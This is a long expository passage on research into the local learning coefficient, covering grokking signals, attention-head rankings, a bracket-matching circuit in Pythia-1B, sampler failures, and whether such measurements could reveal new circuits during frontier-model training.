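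Other researchers have looked for early signs of grokking in curvature. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, for six operations modulo 97. This quantity began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised. It also grew 30- to 50-fold for operations the networks never learned to generalise, so the rise can be a false alarm. Suppressing the part of the gradient that pointed out of the main plane of training prevented grokking, but artificially raising the curvature did not cause it. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applies the same approach to bracket languages and the SCAN language task, with different architectures.

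The intrinsic dimension of activations was more specific in a small test. In *Less is More*, it fell in the runs that grokked. In the two runs that did not grok, which trained on only 10 and 15 per cent of the data, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) tracks another measure on addition modulo 37, alongside the weight norm and relative flatness.

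All these studies compared their measures with the date of generalisation rather than with an LLC curve. Manning-Coe and colleagues computed both the LLC and measures based on Fisher information. They found with the Fisher measures that a grokking network follows a nearly straight path through the space of models, but they used the LLC to study pruning, so the two don't date the same event. Nobody has compared the output-layer test or the activation dimension with the LLC on the same runs, so either might do as well or better.

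There is less work of this kind on attention circuits. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Angelica Chen and others that found spikes in both Fisher information and the intrinsic dimension of a language model's embeddings as its attention heads began to follow syntax. In Pythia-1B, the number of dimensions in one head's output jumped before the head showed an induction pattern. The LLC itself has been compared with the trace in the two-layer model and with the Fisher information that Ji and colleagues computed in Pythia-1B.

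### Ranking heads

Wang and colleagues compared the LLCs of the 16 heads in the two-layer model with their Hessian traces and with three kinds of ablation. By the end of training, the LLC ranked the heads in almost the same order as the ablation that replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. The Hessian trace also gave a similar order. Ablation generally takes less compute than the sampling used to estimate the LLC, so the LLC is hard to justify if the only goal is to rank the heads after training.

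The curves over training differ more. The Hessian trace distinguished induction head 1:7, whose curve peaked late, but the curve for the other induction head, 1:6, looked much like those of the multigram heads. The ablation curves also failed to separate 1:6 clearly from the multigram heads, and they distinguished the current-token head less clearly. However, they showed that head 0:0 behaved differently from the other multigram heads for much of training. Wang and colleagues found that this head attended mainly to spaces early on, so the ablations picked up a real difference that was less obvious in the LLC.

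These judgements are less even-handed than they seem, because Wang and colleagues ran clustering algorithms on the LLC curves but judged the trace and ablation curves by eye. An algorithm might have separated 1:6 from the multigram heads using its ablation curve, which they say has a different shape. They also did not compute the other measures for their three additional models, so the comparison of rankings comes from a single seed.

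The trace and the LLC estimate could also rank heads similarly because, when most curvatures are well below γ/(nβ), the quadratic formula makes the LLC estimate nearly proportional to the trace. The two would then put heads in the same order whether or not the LLC measured anything beyond the trace. Wang and colleagues point out that the two are unlikely to share errors, since the trace uses second derivatives at one point while the LLC estimate uses losses and gradients at many. That is true of numerical errors, but it doesn't rule out similar rankings caused by this proportionality.

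### Predicting something new

Wang and colleagues used the LLC to make two predictions that held up, one about head 1:6 and code and the other about the multigram circuit. They also tried the Hessian trace on code, but it was very noisy, barely changed at most stage boundaries and gave no information beyond the trace on ordinary text. They consider this result inconclusive because the problem may lie in how they computed the trace.

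The work on the multigram circuit did not compare the LLC with simpler measures. The prediction came from measuring the LLC against the outputs of a one-layer model, and one could compute a Hessian trace or an ablation score against the same outputs.

Researchers have used the LLC to form hypotheses that turned out to be right, but no one has shown that a simpler measure would have missed them. The three additional models would allow a fair comparison. Separate teams could each take one measure and write down which heads they expect to change roles, and when, before running the interventions. Counting the failed predictions as well as the successful ones would show how often each measure misleads researchers.

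## Testing in a billion-parameter model

Most of the tests so far used networks that researchers had trained for the purpose, with at most a few million parameters. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an ordinary pretrained language model whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. They first used interventions alone to establish a circuit for matching brackets. They then measured the geometry of every attention head and MLP block at every checkpoint and compared these measurements with the effects of ablation.

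### Bracket matching

The task uses strings of correctly nested brackets, known as a Dyck language. A simple algorithm solves it with a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end, called the top. The algorithm adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top item when it reaches a closing bracket. After "( [", the top item is "[", so the next closing bracket must be "]".

Ji and colleagues used strings of 128 tokens with four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. They scored the model only where the next token was a closing bracket. They chose this task because at every position the algorithm exactly determines the nesting depth, the type of bracket on top of the stack and the distance back to the opening bracket that needs closing. Researchers can therefore check probes and interventions against known answers.

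Even when an algorithm for the task is known, a model might use a different one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets had widely varying attention patterns, most of which did not resemble a stack. Attention patterns alone would therefore have been weak evidence for a circuit in Pythia-1B.

Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. At the final checkpoint, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the scored positions, an opening bracket at 31 per cent, the wrong closing bracket at 6 per cent and some other token at 3.5 per cent. An opening bracket was legal at 89 per cent of these positions, so many of the errors were reasonable continuations. Among the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

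### A circuit in five stages

To find candidates for the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each of the model's 144 components (16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block). They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until the model recovered 80 per cent of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They then used probes, attention patterns and path patching to propose roles for 26 components. As before, 7:4 means head 4 in layer 7.

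| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP block and all eight heads of layer 0 | Identify the current token |
| 2 | MLP blocks of layers 1–5, heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 | Read the type of bracket to close |
| 4 | MLP block of layer 11 | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLP blocks of layers 13–15 | Adjust the final prediction |

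They tested these roles on 384 new strings. They had used earlier strings to find 24 directions in the activations that encode the type of bracket at each place in the stack. Removing these directions from the outputs of the eight stage-2 components cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. In a second test, they removed three directions from 15 later components. These directions distinguish the four closing brackets, and removing them reduced accuracy to 39.3 per cent.

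These tests are strong evidence that the directions are necessary, because the random controls show that the damage depends on which directions are missing. The evidence that they are sufficient is weaker. When Ji and colleagues kept only the identified directions in the outputs of 24 components, the model retained 76 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket, so these directions leave about a quarter of that preference unexplained.

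Some components in the circuit push the model away from the right answer. Removing the three answer directions from any one of the last three MLP blocks raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The geometric measure cannot be negative, so Ji and colleagues compared it with the size of an ablation's effect on the predictions, whether helpful or harmful.

### Why the usual sampler failed

Ji and colleagues estimated a refined LLC for each component, using the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. They accepted a draw only if it left the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. The divergence could be at most 0.02, the ordinary loss could change by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and no weight matrix could move by more than half the typical size of its entries.

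Plain SGLD did not stay in this region. Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. The last column of the table shows the average loss on closing brackets while the sampler moved all the weights of the final model.

| Sampler | Shift relative to weight size | Chains that ended in the region | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1.38 |
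| Very weak spring (γ at most 0.1) | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard spring (γ = 100) | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard spring, steps ten times larger | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong spring (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The noise caused most of the movement. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, 160 steps spread each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, several times the size of a typical weight. With the weakest spring, the loss approached 10.8, the loss of a model that gives all 50,000 or so tokens equal probability. With the standard spring and small steps, the loss fell below its starting value because the sampler was in effect training the model on the test strings, and at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative.

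Keeping the weights within about 5 per cent of their typical size would require a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the gradient hardly influences the sampler, so the draws follow the prior, the bell-shaped distribution that the spring alone would produce, and no longer favour directions in which the loss is flat.

Restricting the draws to the region did not remove this difficulty. Ji and colleagues took 256 random draws per component from the prior and gave more weight to those with lower divergence. The resulting estimate was reliable only at settings where the weighting barely mattered, and there it was proportional to the component's average curvature to within 0.4 per cent. For other settings, they mostly used the quadratic formula for the estimator, with curvatures calculated from the Fisher information matrix.

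The failure may not extend to every sampler. Ji and colleagues did not test preconditioned SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland found more accurate than plain SGLD in deep linear networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used preconditioned SGLD on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The sampling chains for Pythia-1B may also have left the region. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and 100 steps of size 3 × 10⁻⁵. Without preconditioning, these settings would spread each weight by about 0.045, slightly more than the standard settings that took Ji and colleagues' chains out of the region. Preconditioning could make the spread smaller or larger. Recording how far the weights move and how much the predictions change would show whether the estimates describe the trained model or a damaged one.

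### From independent responses to the LLC

Ji and colleagues also proved that a component's LLC is half the rank of its response map, if that rank is the same everywhere near the trained weights. The response map is the function from the component's weights to the resulting changes in the log-odds of every possible next token at every scored position. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter those log-odds.

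The proof uses the fact that, near the trained weights, the divergence lies between two fixed multiples of the list's squared length. If the rank is 3 throughout, a change of coordinates makes the predictions depend on only three coordinates, and the divergence rises like a sum of three squares. Each square contributes ½ to the LLC, for a total of 1.5.

The condition on the rank of the Fisher matrix excludes some of the most interesting cases. Take a model with two weights, x and y, whose loss is (y + x²)². Its rank is 1 everywhere and its LLC is ½, as the proposition requires. A refined LLC for the component x would hold y at zero, which makes the loss x⁴ and the LLC ¼. The rank is then 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so the proposition does not apply. When it does apply, the LLC is half the rank and so contains no information beyond curvature.

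The proposition also does not imply that a component with a high LLC has a large effect. Suppose a component outputs sθ, where the trained value of θ is 1, and the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1 around that output. The divergence is ½s²(θ − 1)², so the LLC is ½ for any positive s. Ablating the component by setting θ to zero gives a divergence of ½s², which is 0.005 when s = 0.1 and 2 when s = 2. The total curvature is s², so unlike the LLC, it grows with the ablation effect.

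### Curvature and ablation during training

Ji and colleagues first compared the components at the final checkpoint. The estimated LLC ranked them in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 over all 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks. Component size cannot explain the agreement within each group. But at the settings used, the estimate ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997). The result supports a link between curvature and ablation, but gives no reason to prefer the LLC to the trace.

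The comparison over training used rank correlations between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next, adjusted for changes in the model's loss, the size of the component's weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97 per cent of components had a positive correlation. For a panel of 33 components, the median was 0.55 on both the original batch of strings and a fresh one.

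Much of this agreement comes from a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. Replacing it with the effect of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. For 82 per cent of components, the trace followed the component's own effect more closely than it typically followed another's, so some of the association is specific to individual components. The table shows the same comparison for three other measures, which the researchers also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

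| Measure | Own ablation effect | Median effect in the model | Own effect, circuit | Own effect, other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Directions count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | – | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The Fisher trace followed ablation almost as well outside the circuit as inside it. The main result is therefore a comparison of curvature with ablation across the whole model, and would be much the same if Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. The circuit matters more for the directions count, which behaves very differently for components inside the circuit and those outside it.

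The gain Fisher measures how quickly the predictions change when one scales a component's output slightly up or down. It is highly specific to each component, but it is close to a small ablation, since full ablation scales the same output to zero. Its correlation of 0.97 mainly shows that small and large versions of this intervention have similar effects. The gain Fisher covers only one direction among the millions in a component's weights, so this correlation is not evidence that the LLC would perform equally well.

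A component's Fisher trace can also change because of other parts of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from the weights of two checkpoints to divide each change in the trace among its possible sources. On average, layers after the component accounted for 44 per cent of the change, layers before it for 35 per cent and its own weights for 21 per cent. The traces rose late in training mainly because the components' inputs had changed. If refined LLC estimates behave similarly, a bend in one head's curve could come from learning elsewhere in the network.

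### What the directions count misses

The directions count is the measure closest to the LLC. It is the value of the quadratic formula at a large nβ/γ. Ji and colleagues set nβ/γ to 1,000,000, with weights measured relative to their typical size.

The count followed changes in the components' ablation effects fairly well outside the circuit, but inside it the correlation was only 0.09. That correlation was also low for heads and MLP blocks separately, so the mix of component types does not explain the difference. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, as when s increases in the example with output sθ.

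This result is a serious problem for using the LLC to monitor a circuit after it forms, because a component could become much more influential while its LLC stayed the same. The result is less informative about whether the LLC responds when a circuit first appears. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints up to step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps, so 138 of the 148 checkpoints in the statistics come after step 2,000. By that step, a probe could already recover the distance to the matching opening bracket about as well as at the end of training.

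But the circuit was still changing later. On strings with two bracket types, ablating head 7:4 worsened the model's performance at step 1,000 but improved it at step 32,000, while head 7:2 still contributed at the end. The correlations therefore describe a circuit whose components were changing roles, and they include very few checkpoints from when the model first learned to represent the brackets.

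The count also did not level off as nβ/γ increased, because there is no clear gap between steep and shallow directions. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ up to 1,000,000, and faster beyond that. At the chosen setting, it was roughly 2,000 for a typical head at the final checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates only in the hundreds for whole Pythia models, and acknowledge that the values depend on the settings. The two studies used different data, but one would expect a whole model to be at least as constrained as one of its heads. Neither number is likely to be close to the true LLC.

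### Terms beyond curvature

Any advantage the LLC has over curvature should appear where the loss departs from a parabola. Ji and colleagues measured this departure with a quartic coefficient, B. Averaged over random directions, the divergence at distance r is approximately Ar² + Br⁴, where A is half the sum of the curvatures. The r³ term disappears because moves in opposite directions cancel it.

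Inside the permitted region, the quartic term typically changed the estimate by only 0.03 per cent in the 33-component panel at nβ/γ = 10,000. Its changes had almost no relation to changes in a component's ablation effect. The estimates in this region therefore contain little information beyond curvature.

The quartic coefficient did correlate with the plain SGLD estimates, with a median correlation of 0.50 over training, while the Fisher trace had almost no relation to them. When the sampler moves far from the trained weights, its estimates therefore seem to depend on how the loss grows beyond the parabola, which is mostly another model-wide trend. But these SGLD estimates used the very weak spring and nβ = 1.77, far below the values of about 20 to 30 in the studies of small language models, so more usual settings might give different results.

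### Components that work together

Ablating or measuring components one at a time can miss a role that several of them share. Suppose two components with outputs a and b are combined as a + b − ab, and both outputs are 1. Setting either output to zero leaves the result at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Near the trained values, the squared error has the form u²v², where u and v are the two components' deviations from those values. This error stays at zero when only one component varies, so the components' refined LLCs miss the shared role too.

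The eight heads in layer 0 are similarly redundant. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, whereas the reductions from ablating each separately summed to only 0.08. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of their separate ablation effects on the predictions (0.71 for changes), but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). Someone monitoring heads individually, with ablation or geometry, could therefore overlook the group.

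Ji and colleagues also measured how changing one component alters the network's response to another. They compared this interaction with the part of the effect of ablating both components that adding their separate effects on the token scores could not explain. Over 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation during training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches, compared with about 0.05 for 43 matched control pairs. The difference is repeatable but small, and it may depend heavily on pairs of layer-0 heads, which make up 28 of the 43 circuit pairs.

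### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, the agreement was much weaker on natural text containing brackets. The rank correlation between the LLC estimate and the ablation effect fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among heads alone it was −0.18. This result calls for caution because the natural text had just 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. Ji and colleagues point out that they had not identified the circuit on natural text, but this does not explain the drop, because the comparison uses only the estimates and ablations of all 144 components on the same inputs.

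The result also depends on the units used for the weights. When Ji and colleagues moved every weight by the same absolute amount on average, instead of in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This changed the overall size of the perturbations too, so the units may not be the only cause. The true LLC would be the same in any units, so the agreement partly reflects a choice that the theory does not determine. All of these measurements come from a single training run of Pythia-1B, and testing on fresh input strings cannot show whether another run would give the same correlations.

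## Reading the coefficient in frontier models

Suppose the estimated LLC of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, rises sharply between two checkpoints of its training. A developer who concludes that the model has just built a new circuit relies on four premises:

1. The estimate still measures degeneracy in a model of that size.
2. Large models form circuits in distinct steps.
3. One new circuit changes the estimate enough to stand out.
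4. Nothing else in the training run changes the estimate in the same way.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 per cent. A developer who instead treats a flat curve as reassurance doesn't need the fourth premise, but needs the third to hold for every circuit that might be dangerous.

### Whether the estimate stays valid

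Computing power is not the main obstacle. Timaeus, a research organisation behind much of the work on the LLC, reported in early 2025 that a few hundred draws often gave consistent measurements, even in models with billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues produced one estimate for Pythia-6.9B in about 3.5 hours on a single GPU. But consistent estimates can all be wrong in the same way, and in Pythia-1B the standard sampler moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed.

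Urdshals and colleagues therefore used compressibility as an independent check. They rounded every weight in a model to a grid of evenly spaced values, then searched for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A more degenerate solution should allow a coarser grid. In models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of grid values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over long stretches of training (R² of at least 0.98).

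Rounding involves no sampling, so sampling errors cannot explain why the two measurements agree. They could agree simply because both rise during training, though. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting the number of grid values against the training step gave similar curves, and they left some checkpoints out of the fitted lines. Another quantity that grows smoothly during training might have fitted about as well. Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did in Pythia-1B, would be a stricter test.

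The LLC estimates also don't fit the theory. Urdshals and colleagues derive that each weight needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits, where d is the number of weights and ε the permitted rise in loss. Their LLC estimates are in the hundreds. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so an LLC of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights gives 0.00000007 bits per weight, although even a choice between two values takes one bit. The derivation leaves out the constant in the volume law, which depends on how steep the loss is and can matter a great deal in so many dimensions. Either the true LLC is far higher than the estimates, or compressibility depends mostly on that constant. The experiment shows that the estimates contain some information about large models, but not that they measure degeneracy.

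### Whether circuits form in distinct steps

The whole-model curves show little sign of jumps. The estimated LLC rose smoothly in every Pythia model above 70 million parameters that Urdshals and colleagues tested. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000, so they could have missed earlier transitions, but new circuits presumably formed after step 2,000 as well.

If many small changes overlap, we would expect a smooth curve. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, give an idea of how many there might be. They computed the susceptibility of each attention head in Pythia-14M to each of 780,000 tokens in context. They grouped tokens whose susceptibilities were similar across the heads and found 510 clusters. One cluster contains letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks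 that mark italics, so the clusters depend on a token's function as well as its identity.

If the model learned these 510 patterns at random times, and each took 1 per cent of the run to learn, it would be learning about five at any moment. The whole-model curve would then look fairly smooth even if the model learned every pattern in a clear step. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured when the model learned each cluster, but it suggests that single circuits are hard to detect in a whole-model curve. Even the six-feature superposition model showed clear transitions in only about a quarter of its runs.

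Gordon and colleagues also checked whether the clusters persist in larger models. When they recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster still lay much closer together than randomly chosen tokens. When they searched for clusters afresh in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest several possible causes, including that sampling is harder in more dimensions and that larger models respond to more patterns.

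As an independent check, they compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. About half of the clusters (259 of 510) matched a feature in Pythia-70M. This is good evidence that both methods pick up the same patterns in text, but weaker evidence about circuits, because neither the clusters nor the matches identify which components carry out a computation, and the features came from a different model than the clusters did.

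### Whether one circuit is large enough to see

The LLC of a whole model depends on the average loss, so a circuit's effect on the LLC depends on how often the circuit matters. Induction heads help with almost every kind of ordinary text, yet the stages in which they formed accounted for only 12 per cent of the net rise in the two-layer language model's estimated LLC.

A rarely used ability would be much harder to detect. Suppose it matters for one token in a million, and moving the weights in a certain direction changes the loss only on those tokens, with a curvature of 1,000. Averaged over all text, the curvature is 0.001. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so by the quadratic formula the direction would add about 0.00005 to the estimate, instead of the ½ it adds to the true LLC. Their sampler adapts its step sizes, which complicates the calculation but is unlikely to increase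 the contribution 10,000-fold.

A developer could get around this by estimating a refined LLC on text that uses the ability, which would restore the ability's full curvature. But the developer would have to know which ability to look for, and could simply test the model for it at each checkpoint. The refined LLC would be worth the extra work only if it changed before the behaviour did, or distinguished two mechanisms that behave alike.

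In Pythia-1B, the count of constrained directions hardly tracked the growing influence of the bracket circuit's components, so even a heavily used circuit can be hard to follow with this measure.

### Whether other changes look the same

Urdshals and colleagues found a very large estimated LLC for Pythia-14M at step 90,000, probably a false alarm, which they attributed to instability in the original training run. They left this checkpoint out of several analyses and excluded all later ones from the study. That was reasonable for a study of compression. In a frontier run, however, someone would have to decide whether such a spike came from a new circuit or a training fault, without a reference to check against.

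Developers also change the learning rate and data mixture during training. Either change can alter the slope and steepness of the loss around a checkpoint, both of which affect the learning-coefficient estimate.

After the initial training on text, developers post-train the model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for them. The LLC is defined for a particular loss, so estimates for text prediction and for a reward describe different loss landscapes. Using the text-prediction loss throughout would make the estimates comparable, but the post-trained model would no longer be near a minimum of that loss. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain abilities gained through post-training.

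*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes some theoretical progress by replacing the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. It proposes measuring susceptibilities to changes in the reward or in the agent's starting situations. Its experiments used small agents, so they don't show whether the method would work on a language model.

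### A reward model with nine billion parameters

The largest model with published measurements of this kind seems to be a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Because the better answer is often longer, the models tend to favour length and elaborate formatting.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a model based on Gemma 2 9B. They used a benchmark with easy pairs, where the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard pairs, where the wrong answer is. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how increasing its weight would change the expected loss on each part of the benchmark. They solved for the weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, and retrained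 the model from the start with them. They used the same weights to train three other models, without sampling those models. The table gives average accuracies over five seeds.

| Model | Hard pairs, before | Hard pairs, after | Easy pairs, before | Easy pairs, after | Change on a second benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 73.6% | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% | 57.6% | 85.8% | 68.1% | −3.2 |
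| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 71.7% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 49.4% | 86.2% | 84.2% | −0.6 |

The intervention clearly reduced the bias in the Gemma models. Weights based only on answer length did far worse, so the susceptibilities reflect more than length. As a side effect, accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44 points for prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they reset the weights of those pairs to normal and retrained, accuracy fell by only 13 points.

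Wang and colleagues checked the measurements against benchmark accuracy, which limits what their experiment adds to the argument about frontier models. The main benchmark had defined the target, and they consulted the second when choosing settings. No one had identified a circuit for length bias in the model, and the experiment did not measure an LLC or track one through training. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can guide a change of data in a large model, which is useful by itself, but it doesn't test whether they reveal mechanisms.

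The reweighting was also far stronger than the very small changes the theory covers. About 5 per cent of the pairs got negative weights, so Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the change and call its success at this strength an empirical finding. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A competing method that suppresses formatting features without retraining had improved accuracy on hard pairs by 13.2 points in a different reward model.

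### The case for a general theory

Proponents, including Murfet, argue that an experiment is more informative when it tests a general theory. An isolated finding about a small transformer may apply only to that transformer. Singular learning theory applies to a very wide class of models, so on this view a successful prediction in a small network also supports using the theory in a large one.

In 2023, Murfet predicted from the free energy formula that networks would go through stages in which the loss stays roughly constant and the LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues later found stages with a falling LLC in both of their transformers, though the language model's loss was still improving during that stage.

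*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error long before thermodynamics explained it. After a boiler explosion in 1817, a British parliamentary committee recommended safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland argues that such measures help under known conditions, but that engineers need a theory to predict what happens at pressures nobody has tried.

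The argument from generality is sound for the theorems, which hold for large networks as well as small ones if their conditions are met. But inferring a circuit from an LLC curve also depends on steps that are not theorems, including the correspondence between gradient descent and Bayesian learning (which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis), the sampler's accuracy in large transformers, and the link between degeneracy and circuits. Success in small networks is only experimental evidence for these steps, and it becomes weaker the further one goes from the conditions tested. Timaeus said that its results did not establish whether the techniques would scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

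### What the critics say

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Joar Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Its example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree four. The theory applies to this model, but whether the model favours polynomials that a person would expect to generalise depends on how its parameters map to functions. The lookup table with a lower LLC than a simple copying rule illustrates much the same point.

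A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* noted that many parameter settings in the example also produce the zero function, and was unsure which function had the lower LLC. This is an objection to the example more than to the principle. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought that Skalse had described a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently says. He added that researchers are free to study how Skalse's preferred explanation relates to the learning coefficient.

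Skalse's criticism matters most for anyone who takes a low LLC as a sign that a frontier model has learned a simple or safe rule. It matters less for the claim that the LLC changes when a circuit forms, which could be true even if the theory explained nothing about generalisation.

Dmitry Vaintrob's objection, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, applies to both uses. The theory is exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data its errors can be very large in a network with many parameters. The exact result also requires the degeneracy to be exact. For example, the loss x⁴ + 0.001x² has an LLC of ½ because the quadratic term dominates near zero. At losses above roughly 10⁻⁶ the x⁴ term dominates, so with fewer than about a million examples the model behaves as if its LLC were ¼.

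A proponent can answer that people want to measure the behaviour at a realistic amount of data. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that the sampler's temperature acts as a resolution setting, so the estimate describes the landscape at a chosen level of detail. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of the true LLC, which is that it does not depend on such a choice. Urdshals and colleagues say the effect of the temperature is not yet fully understood.

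Other critics accept that researchers have used the theory to make correct predictions in small transformers, but doubt that these predictions were hard to make. They suspect that nearly any test for a large change in the network would have found the same transitions. The Hessian trace did predict grokking as well as the LLC did, though it missed a stage boundary in the language model. The critics want researchers to use the LLC to answer a question about a large model that they could not have answered with a simpler method.

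### Why large models have few reference circuits

Repeating the tests on known circuits in larger models would be the most direct way to settle these arguments, but few such circuits are known. Even on bracket matching, a task with a known algorithm, Ji and colleagues could explain only part of Pythia-1B's behaviour. Researchers have no known algorithm to compare with when a frontier model writes a legal argument or plans a cyberattack.

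The laboratories with the best access to large models have also moved away from complete accounts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, which has proven difficult, and now puts more effort into safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The shift therefore doesn't show that complete accounts are impossible, but fewer people are likely to be producing them.

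### Tests between toy networks and frontier models

Researchers could get around the shortage by building circuits into networks themselves, for example by writing an algorithm as a program and translating it into a transformer's weights. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers that people can write, or train, as readable programs. Researchers would then know exactly what each component does, and could translate two programs for the same task to test whether the LLC distinguishes different mechanisms with identical behaviour. However, translated weights often contain many exact zeros, so their degeneracy may differ from that of trained weights. Adding a little noise to the translated weights and then training the network further would make the test more realistic.

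Planting a circuit during ordinary training would test the premises more directly. Wang and Murfet have already encouraged and suppressed induction heads by reweighting data in a small model. In a billion-parameter model, researchers could add text in an artificial language whose rule requires a new circuit, starting at a step they choose. Repeating this with the language making up 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the data would show how common a pattern must be before its circuit becomes visible in the LLC. Control runs could include the same amount of artificial text without any rule. If the LLC changed just as much in those runs, the change would be due to the new data rather than to a circuit.

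The people reading the curves should not know which runs contain the rule. One team could toss a coin for each of 20 runs to decide whether to include the rule, and a second team could use only the LLC estimates to say which runs had formed the circuit and when. A team that guessed would classify 15 or more runs correctly only about 2 per cent of the time. For comparison, a third team should try the same task with the loss curve and the Fisher trace.

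These experiments would still use circuits that researchers chose for convenience. Natural circuits in models of one to ten billion parameters would be a harder test, and Ji and colleagues have shown how to establish one by intervention alone. The next attempt would need several training runs, with checkpoints close enough together to observe a circuit as it forms. It should also use ordinary text, where the LLC estimates for Pythia-1B agreed with ablation much less than on artificial brackets.
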